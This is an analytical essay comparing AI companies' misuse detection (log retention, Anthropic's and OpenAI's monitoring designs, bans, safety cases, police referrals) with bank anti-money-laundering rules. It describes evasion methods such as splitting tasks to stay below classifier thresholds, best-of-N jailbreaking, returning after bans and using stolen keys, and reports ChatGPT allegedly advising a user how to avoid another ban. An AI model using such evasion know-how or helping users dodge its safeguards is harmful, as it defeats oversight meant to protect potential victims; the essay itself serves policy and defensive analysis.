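Splitting a task across AI requests or accounts is weaker evidence of bad intent than splitting up cash transactions at a bank. The Supreme Court has suggested innocent reasons for splitting up cash transactions, but most people have no need to do it. Programmers routinely break large tasks into small requests because the results are better, and many people keep separate accounts for work and home. An AI company that treated splitting alone as suspicious would flag a large share of its best customers.

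Finally, AI users usually can't look up a classifier's threshold the way anyone can look up the $10,000 rule. This makes it harder for them to judge how small the pieces of a task must be to stay below the threshold, although they can learn something from each refusal.

### Sharing records between rivals

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered US financial institutions share information with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. The table combines figures from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), its *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and its review of 2025.

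| Fiscal year | Registered institutions | Institutions that cited sharing in a SAR | SARs that cited sharing | Share of all SARs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | 26,400 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 7,200 | 1,690 | 65,480 | 1.4% |

Sharing has grown quickly from a low base, but most registered institutions never mention it in a report. Nearly all the growth in 2025 came from existing users of the system citing it more often. The figures do not show how many of these reports led to anything.

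Under section 314(a), the authorities can ask thousands of institutions at once whether they hold accounts or transactions for a named suspect. In fiscal year 2025 they submitted the names of 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of about nine per suspect. Suspects' accounts and transactions are evidently often spread over several institutions, none of which would see all of them.

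FinCEN's database also brings together reports from different banks. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, had a main subject who appeared in at least one report, but only 11.7% began with a report. Anthony counts 275 such cases against the 28.7 million reports that institutions filed that year, and considers this proof that the system doesn't work. His count leaves out other agencies and cases in which a report helped an existing investigation. But the 88.6% figure probably overstates how useful the reports are, because a suspect can appear in a report that didn't help investigators.

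AI companies have the same need to share information. De Mello Barreto points out that a banned user can move to another model, or use several at once to avoid detection, and argues for a central reporting system that would warn other developers. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. De Mello Barreto also warns that if a law requires companies to report misuse but not to look for it, some may decide not to look.

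Some companies already share information voluntarily. Anthropic says it passes intelligence to the authorities and industry partners where appropriate, and its September report includes technical traces that others can search for. Outside reports can also help Anthropic. Its description of a Russian espionage group fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, and Microsoft had already publicly described the method the group used against hotel guests.

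This kind of sharing works for operations that somebody has already discovered, but it helps much less when a project is divided so thinly that no company becomes suspicious. If the five accounts in the example were with five different AI companies, each company would calculate a probability of 0.002% and have nothing worth reporting.

To find such a project, the companies would have to pool faint suspicions as well as confirmed cases. Up to one harmless user in 16 could reach four points by chance, so for every million users the companies might exchange data on as many as 62,500 harmless ones to find one misuser. They would also need a reliable way to match accounts across services, which is difficult when they have not checked who their users are.

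Even sharing confirmed cases is risky, because companies sometimes ban the wrong people and reverse the ban only on appeal. If rivals had already acted on such a ban, the user might have lost access to several services at once. A company that receives a shared warning should therefore check its own records, much as a bank searches for an account after a section 314(a) request, and should not ban the user automatically.

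## Whether the logs may be kept and who may read them

Log review needs stored conversations, and in 2026 AI companies and their business customers argued over who should store them. Under zero data retention, the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing it, so it can't later review a series of requests together. Anthropic and OpenAI both came to consider this a serious gap for their most capable models. Both have since settled on similar designs in which the customer keeps the conversations and the AI company's software searches them. These designs keep the customer's secrets from the AI company's staff, but they work badly when the customer itself is misusing the model.

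### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to give it up to use the new models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats the company already stored.

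Anthropic hoped to catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times, hoping that one version gets through. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. If the automated system flags one, a member of a small approved group can open it, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records the access. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data.

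Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the company's August risk report, where it predicted "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule. Many regulated firms accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive data. The article also points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but never showed that the period had to be 30 days.

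The dispute was only about exceptions to log retention. OpenAI also keeps logs of businesses' API use for up to 30 days by default, and customers need its approval for zero data retention.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests without showing the conversations to OpenAI's staff. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in a separate conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools might detect it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that Microsoft and Databricks were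 among the early testers, and that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consultancy, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives this sequence:

1. A classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it.
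2. The system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy. If the customer uses its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot unlock the record.
4. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related exchanges.
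5. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, and use these to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

Storing only referred and sampled exchanges is good for privacy, but it could leave out the evidence that log review is meant to find. If someone splits a project into 20 requests, none suspicious enough for the classifier to refer, a system that samples 1% of traffic has about a 1.7% chance of keeping at least two of them. At 10%, the chance is 61%. OpenAI can reduce this problem by having the classifier refer many more exchanges than it would block, since a referral doesn't interrupt the user.

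Convective reports that OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September. An appendix to OpenAI's technical white paper, cited in its current documentation, describes a variant called Private Retention, in which the encrypted records stay on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI can require specific customers to use this variant after notifying them in writing. Under Private Retention, no human may review the records unless the law requires it.

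### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed its approach within three months of introducing its rule. On 1 September it announced a system that lets customers store the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 organisations helped with the design, among them a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention until the system was ready.

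The customer's prompts and the model's answers go into the customer's own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen customer credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Anthropic did not give the window's length in its announcement. When the software finds a worrying pattern, it alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate.

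The public beta opened in late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes each alert as a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can feed these cases into the software it already uses to track threats. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

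| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations sit | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud storage | In the customer's cloud storage |
| Who controls the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer, if it turns this option on | The customer |
| What the software reads | Conversations from the past 30 days | Referred and sampled exchanges | A rolling window of traffic |
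| What the AI company's staff can see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity of the alert | No conversations |
| Who investigates | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

The last column describes the full set of protections. Each is optional, so a customer can store its own data and still let Anthropic's staff review flags.

### When the customer is the misuser

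Suppose a small company buys access to a model in order to plan cyberattacks. Under the 30-day rule, an approved reviewer at Anthropic can read the flagged conversations, find out what the company is doing and ban it.

Under the full version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert goes to the customer, even if the customer is the attacker. An attacker would have no reason to act on the alert and would learn from it that their recent work looked suspicious. The life-science platform that rerouted its requests whenever Claude refused them would have found such alerts very useful. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it also receives a signal that would let it close the account. Without one, its main protections against a dishonest customer are the real-time classifiers and whatever checks it makes before accepting the customer.

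The design works much better in a large company where one employee is misusing the model, because the security team is independent of the suspect and probably wants to catch them. Banks already monitor their own staff, which may be one reason their security chiefs were comfortable with the design.

Private Safety Processing gives OpenAI only limited information to act on. If only one alert in ten reflects real misuse, a company that cuts off every customer with an alert will wrongly cut off nine for each guilty one. OpenAI therefore depends on appeals to correct its mistakes. An honest customer can usually show OpenAI the conversations, which a guilty one would rather not do. But refusing proves little, because an honest customer such as a law firm may have a duty to keep them confidential.

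OpenAI has reserved a stronger power, which it calls Safety Retention, to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or move to another model. A US bank, by contrast, is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

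For this kind of misuse, the 30-day rule is the strongest of the three. Private Safety Processing is a reasonable compromise because someone outside the suspect company can still act. Sending the alert only to the customer relies on the suspect company to report itself.

### When someone steals a customer's credentials

A thief who uses a stolen API key is the opposite problem, because the customer wants the thief caught and knows things that the AI company doesn't. The customer's security team can ask whether any of its engineers sent the requests and cancel the key if none did, much as a cardholder can tell a bank which payments were not theirs. Both new designs should work well here, and far better than a filter that checks each request alone.

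The alerts help only if the customer reads them. Help Net Security warns security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". Small firms may leave it unattended, and even Block, which had a compliance department, fell months behind. A thief with wider access to the customer's systems could also read the alerts or delete the stored conversations, but could not reach records held by the AI company.

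Attackers may also use keys from several victims. Pogorelec cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If a thief splits the work evenly across five victims' keys, each victim's security team can see only a fifth of it. OpenAI could notice five similar alerts, but without the conversations its staff would struggle to show that the alerts were connected.

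When only the customer reviews the logs, the findings are also less likely to improve the classifiers that block misuse. Anthropic normally retrains its classifiers using what its investigators learn, but Pogorelec reports that the company does not train them on data from the new system. If one bank's staff discover a new attack method, other customers benefit only if the bank chooses to report it.

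### The argument against keeping logs

Conversations with an AI model reveal far more than payments do. A bank may know that a customer paid a clinic, while an AI company may have a log in which the customer describes their symptoms, their fears and things they have not told their family. De Mello Barreto notes that some people treat AI companions as close personal relationships. Business logs can also expose people who have never used the model, such as the client in a legal memo or the patient in a drug-safety report.

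Almost all users have done nothing wrong. If one in a million misuses the AI, a company that logs every user stores the private conversations of 999,999 innocent people for each misuser.

Someone can steal the logs a company stores, and a court can order the company to hand them over. Discarding the logs removes both risks. A provider that holds the logs of thousands of businesses is an obvious target for spies, who could steal from all of those businesses at once. A promise to delete logs is also weaker than a promise not to store them, because a court can order a company to preserve records it would otherwise have deleted.

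Monitoring tends to expand. The $10,000 threshold for US cash reporting has not risen with inflation, so it now catches payments worth about a seventh of the original amount in real terms, without any new vote. A log kept to find bioweapons developers would be just as useful to a government looking for a journalist's source. Police have already abused other stores of data. According to The Next Web, the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August after dozens of such cases.

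Letting the customer hold the log removes only some of these dangers. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that where a compulsory copy is kept is a separate question from whether one exists at all. Both new designs are for businesses, so neither helps individuals. The privacy argument is strongest for people who confide in a chatbot through a consumer plan, but they have no zero-retention option, and the 2026 dispute left them out.

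### Replies to the privacy argument

Supporters of log review can answer that storing a conversation doesn't mean letting people read it. Anthropic's restrictions on access do protect users, especially since its reviewers cannot erase the record of what they opened. But an access log can only help to punish snooping after it happens, and only if someone independent reads it. Eligible organisations can get their own access logs from Anthropic, which is better than relying on the company to check itself.

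Deleting old conversations limits how much a thief can take at once. A company that keeps conversations for 30 days has about a twelfth as much to steal as one that keeps them for a year. But the company cannot go back and search what it has deleted. If Anthropic had deleted its contractors' transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only about the last month of the 11 months when their biology filters were off.

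Anthropic exempts flagged conversations from deletion. When misuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, so the conversations it keeps will mostly belong to innocent people. They will also be among the most sensitive, such as a novelist's questions about poisons or a nurse's about overdoses. Anthropic should delete these conversations promptly once a reviewer has cleared them.

Technology may eventually replace some of the trust that these rules require. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes combining encryption with confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing processes data inside protected hardware designed to keep out even the machine's operator. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which software that hardware is running. Together they could show a customer that only the approved monitoring program had read its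 data, which is much stronger assurance than a written promise. Tetali acknowledges unsolved problems with appeals, incidents and software updates. False alarms are also harder to explain if nobody can look inside the hardware.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argues that zero data retention only moves the work of investigation to the customer.

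### US law on records held by others

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to record their customers' identities and transactions. Banks challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto identifies three features that persuaded the court: the government still needed legal process to see the records, the law covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

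Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the court developed the third-party doctrine. Under this doctrine, people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank, so the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable government searches does not cover it. Applied literally, the doctrine would leave AI conversations unprotected as well.

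Courts have since become more careful with digital records. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails held by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to the location data that phone companies collect. De Mello Barreto draws three tests from *Carpenter* and applies them to AI:

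- *How revealing is the information?* AI conversations can expose intimate thoughts directly, whereas location data only hints at them.
- *How much does it cover?* Use of AI is already vast and still growing.
- *Is its collection inescapable and automatic?* This is the weakest point for AI users, because they choose what to type. It may get stronger as companies build AI into ordinary work tools.

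If courts accept this reasoning, they could strike down a law requiring AI companies to keep every conversation, even though they upheld the equivalent law for banks. De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that might save such a law, including limiting automated scans to a few catastrophic dangers, banning the bulk handover of unflagged conversations, requiring deletion, and letting users sue over improper access.

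These cases restrict the government, so they do not prevent Anthropic from deciding for itself to keep logs. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act does limit companies' access to users' communications, but it has exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the provider's property. Companies usually rely on their privacy policies to show consent, though De Mello Barreto notes that critics often question whether that is enough.

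If the customer stores the logs and the AI company has no copy, investigators have to demand them from the customer, which then knows about the request and can contest it. This benefits an honest business, but police investigating a dishonest one may have to alert their suspect.

### European limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to store personal data for a legitimate purpose, but for no longer than that purpose requires. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes too far in suggesting that storing proprietary data in itself violates the regulation. The difficulty is showing that the storage is necessary, and a provider that cannot explain why it needs 30 days rather than ten is in a weak position. Storing the logs itself helps a European customer keep control of the data, but it still has to justify having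 them and letting another company's software read them.

### Blocking reads every message too

A real-time filter has to read the prompts and answers it screens, so a company that wants no software to read its conversations has as much reason to object to blocking as to log review. Blocking can also leave records. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even for customers with zero data retention, and a record that someone's question scored high for biological weapons is itself sensitive. OpenAI keeps images that it flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, whatever the customer's retention settings.

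A filter that stores nothing differs from a log mainly in how long it holds the content. Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day and each takes 30 seconds. The filter has about 350,000 exchanges in memory at any moment, while a 30-day log holds 30 billion. An intruder who copied everything at one moment would get 86,400 times as many exchanges from the log.

Log review also combines what a person has said on different days, which can reveal an illness or a plan to change jobs that no single message would. It lets a person read the conversations, and lets the company search them later for things it wasn't looking for when they were written. A filter that keeps a running score for each user carries a little of this privacy risk, but the score reveals much less than the conversations do.

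## Whether acting after the fact is soon enough

The loss of privacy from keeping logs is easier to justify if an AI company can use them before the harm happens. A romance scam may run for months, so banning the scammer in the second week still protects everyone they would have met later. But a hacker with a stolen password can copy a business's customer records in an afternoon, and a ban the next morning won't get them back.

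### How fast attackers work and return

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several fast intrusions by suspected affiliates of the data-theft collective ShinyHunters. In one, the attackers began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a third, attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

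Some misuse described in the same report lasted much longer. One affiliate used a stolen API key for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month-long campaign and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. These periods are only a rough guide to how long detection takes, because an attacker may stop using a key for reasons other than being detected.

Banned users can also come back quickly. The operator of the life-science platform behind the chikungunya application regained access within days. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of fraudulent accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to the other. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

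### A simple model of bans

Suppose a company takes *T* days to detect and ban a misuser, who then takes *R* days to get back in, and the cycle repeats. The misuser is active for this share of the time:

share of time active = T / (T + R)

The last column of the table applies the same cycle to a project that needs 60 days of access to the model.

| Days to detection (T) | Days to return (R) | Share of time active | Days to finish the project |
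|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 82% | 72 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 237 |
| 14 | 60 | 19% | 300 |

The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so doubling the time it takes to return helps as much as halving the time it takes to detect misuse. A company that can't easily search its logs faster could therefore get a similar benefit from stricter identity checks on new accounts.

But even if misusers are slow to return, the first victims are not protected. Every new misuser has *T* days before the company acts, so a three-hour intrusion is over by then even if *T* is one day.

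The model assumes that a misuser has one account at a time, but someone with a spare account can return immediately after a ban and stay active without a break. It also assumes that the company eventually catches everyone. If one misuser in ten is never caught, the average share in the second row rises from 25% to about 33%. The model also ignores any work the misuser does on other AI models during a ban, and it counts every active day as equally harmful.

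Both of these times can also change. Anthropic builds detectors around the habits of the people it bans, which should shorten *T* when they return. The banned users also learn, and some give up.

### What a ban is worth in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a set level. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote one for a hypothetical AI company in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They treat a ban as a delay and ask how many people would still carry on.

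Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Red-teamers first try to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests, and the company records how long each answer takes them. Banning them would slow the test, so the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the penalty for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

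The safeguards then delay the attacker's progress as follows:

chance of success after (r/Q + E(r)) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, *Q* is the number they would make per day on an unprotected model, and *E(r)* is the time the safeguards add. If an unprotected model would give someone a 10% chance of success after 60 days, and bans delay them by 240 days, they reach that 10% chance only after 300 days.

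The result depends on how many attackers would persist for that long. Suppose that half of the remaining attackers give up every 30 days, a rate invented for illustration. About 25% would last the 60 days they need without bans. If banned attackers return after three days, they need 72 days and 19% would last, so the bans would stop few projects. If they return after 60 days, they need 300 days and 0.1% would last, so the bans would stop nearly all of them. The share of time attackers are active can therefore understate the value of keeping them out.

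Clymer and colleagues also model the response to a new universal jailbreak. The company in their scenario promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of learning that risk is heading for the limit. In their example simulation, the jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Risk still takes three months to cross the limit because novices need time to complete their projects, so responding within a month is soon enough.

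The researchers call the one-month period arbitrary and the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave open the question of such fast threats. The three-hour intrusion did less damage than the disasters they have in mind, but it shows that a company may have only hours to act.

### Which harms leave time to act

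| Harm | Typical time to harm | What later action can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-news network | Weeks or months to build an audience | Close it before many people see it |
| Romance scam | Weeks | Protect later victims |
| Data theft | Hours | Warn victims, cancel stolen passwords and protect the next target |
| Weapons software | Months | End the model's help, but not remove finished code |
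| Dangerous knowledge | One answer, or many over weeks | Prevent follow-up questions |

Log review has had some of its best results against influence operations, because Anthropic often sees the planning and writing before anything reaches social media. It banned a French advertising agency that had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, most of which had attracted little attention from real readers. Log review was less likely to succeed when an operation already had an audience. Russian state media, for example, put text written with Claude straight into live broadcasts.

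Every day of delay in stopping a scam allows more harm. The dating-app studio used fake personas to talk with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, or nearly 1,800 a day if the pace was steady. A ban one day earlier might have spared many of them.

Detecting a fast intrusion after the fact can still help prevent later ones, because attackers often repeat them. One criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days with similar techniques. If the attacks were evenly spaced, a ban after the first day would have come before about 22 of them. Protecting the companies attacked on the first day would have required a faster safeguard.

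Acting after the fact helps least when the harm consists of copying information. Alibaba's campaign to train its own models on Claude's answers involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, and no ban can recover them. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. According to Anthropic's research, such a model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if few of the copied exchanges concern those subjects.

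### Does anyone act on the reports?

Losing an account is a mild penalty, so detection will deter people from misusing AI only if they expect something worse to follow. The banking record is not encouraging.

At the median bank in the 2018 US survey, the authorities followed up on 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs). The share that police use is probably higher, since investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The US tax investigators' figure of 88.6% isn't comparable with the 4%, because it is a share of their cases, not of reports. Neither figure shows how many of the millions of reports filed each year help to catch anyone.

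The Wolfsberg Group says there is "no reliable evidence" that the growth in reports has produced a proportionate increase in highly useful information or materially reduced money laundering. Its members are banks that pay for the monitoring, so they have an interest in saying this. The authorities could settle much of the argument by telling banks which reports were useful. The group considers this feedback the best measure of the reports' quality.

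Monitoring may still deter some people despite the lack of evidence, and one of the Italian studies inferred from its model that the system had come to deter more laundering. The AI cases are hard to interpret because Anthropic can describe banned users who came back but has no further activity to report from those who gave up. The safety case avoids this problem by assuming that bans waste attackers' time, whether or not they deter anyone.

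### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. According to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the attacker shot two family members at home, then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports about 25 injured.

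OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to Mother Jones (2026), OpenAI's automated system had flagged extensive conversations describing scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but leaders decided the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the ban and the reason for not contacting the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Global News reports that OpenAI referred the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

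The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. O'Leary's letter does not give the date the attacker opened that account, so we can't tell how long she was without access. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the journalist who revealed some of the conversations was still seeking answers from OpenAI in late September.

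The question of who made the decision is now before the courts. According to a news report on the website of the law firm Edelson, victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed 30 more later in the year. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a claim, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police. British Columbia sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled safety staff. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

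In this case, log review found the warning signs nearly eight months before the attack. Even a report that took 129 days, the average for Block, would have reached the police in time. OpenAI failed after detection, when it treated a ban as a sufficient response and then missed the new account. A filter that silently blocked the answers would not have alerted the police either.

A report might still not have prevented the shooting, because the police would have had to recognise the danger and find a lawful way to act on it. The decision whether to report also looks easier in hindsight. Suppose OpenAI banned 2,000 people a year for similar conversations and one of them later attacked someone. If it reported them all, the police would also have to assess the 1,999 who were not going to attack anyone.

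### OpenAI's new referral rules

OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring cases to the police several months before O'Leary's letter of 26 February. A case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules.

In its letter, OpenAI promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. Canada's minister then asked OpenAI to review messages it had flagged in the previous year. The Logic reports that Altman told the minister this work had already begun, and that the minister asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new rules.

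The review of old cases could also show whether the new threshold is too low, if OpenAI published how many of last year's cases it would now refer to the police and the police said how many of those deserved their attention.

### Should the law require reports?

Banks must report suspicious activity, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report it. A legal duty would make that decision depend less on a company's concern for its reputation, which, according to the lawsuits, influenced OpenAI. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged Canada's government to bring chatbots under its planned online-safety law.

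US law already lets a provider disclose a conversation without a court order if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto suggests the law on child sexual abuse material as one model for going further. Companies must report any such material they find, but they do not have to look for it. Courts have accepted the law partly for that reason, with one federal appeals court distinguishing "mandated reporting" from "mandated searching."

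A law closely modelled on SARs would be harder to defend, because banks have to monitor their customers as well as report them. If the government required AI companies to search conversations, a court might treat the search as the government's own and apply the Fourth Amendment. Requiring companies only to report the misuse they find avoids this problem but gives them a reason not to look. De Mello Barreto points to Meta, which reports abuse material from public Facebook feeds but cannot detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages. An AI company could similarly move its models onto users' own devices, where it would not see any misuse it would have to report.

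Banks' experience is another argument against a broad duty to report. The Wolfsberg Group says that banks now file reports whenever they see a warning sign and cannot fully verify that the payments were legitimate, so the threshold for reporting has gradually fallen. An AI company would find it even harder to verify that a user is innocent. A novelist and a future attacker can describe the same shooting, and someone with frightening thoughts may be looking for help. Some people will stop confiding in anyone if they expect the police to be called.

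These objections are much weaker against a narrow duty to report apparent threats to life after a person has reviewed the case. Such a law should set a deadline of hours or days, since the 30 days a US bank has to file a SAR would be far too long. It should also let companies use judgement, so that they do not report nearly everything for fear of a fine.

### When misusers move to another model

A banned user can often get similar help elsewhere, so the value of a ban depends on how good the next best model is. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success with the company's model, 7% with a rival's and 2% without AI. If the user switches to the rival's model, the ban lowers the chance by three percentage points, rather than the eight it would if the user went without AI.

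Some of the people Anthropic banned, such as the operator of the life-science platform, already had an alternative to Claude. A developer in China who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the default scenario, had connected the software to a model running on an internal network.

Misuse is harder to control with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer never receives the prompts, so it cannot block answers or review logs, and it cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.

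The developer can only try to make the model safer before releasing it. Clymer and colleagues describe two methods. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data, which may not work well because so much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. The other is "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge after training, but researchers have found ways around current forms of it.

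A customer whose bank closes their account can go to another bank, but that bank must check their identity, monitor their payments and report any suspicions to the same national authority. The authority may then notice a pattern that neither bank could see alone. A banned AI user may need only a new email address to start again, and no central body collects AI companies' suspicions about most kinds of misuse.

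The closest financial equivalent of an open-weight model is cash, which people can use without a bank being able to refuse or record the transaction. Launderers with large amounts of cash usually want to move it into the banking system eventually, which gives a bank a chance to notice them. Someone running an open-weight model never has to come back to an AI company, so any later check has to come from someone else, such as the supplier of a dangerous material or the security team of a company under attack.
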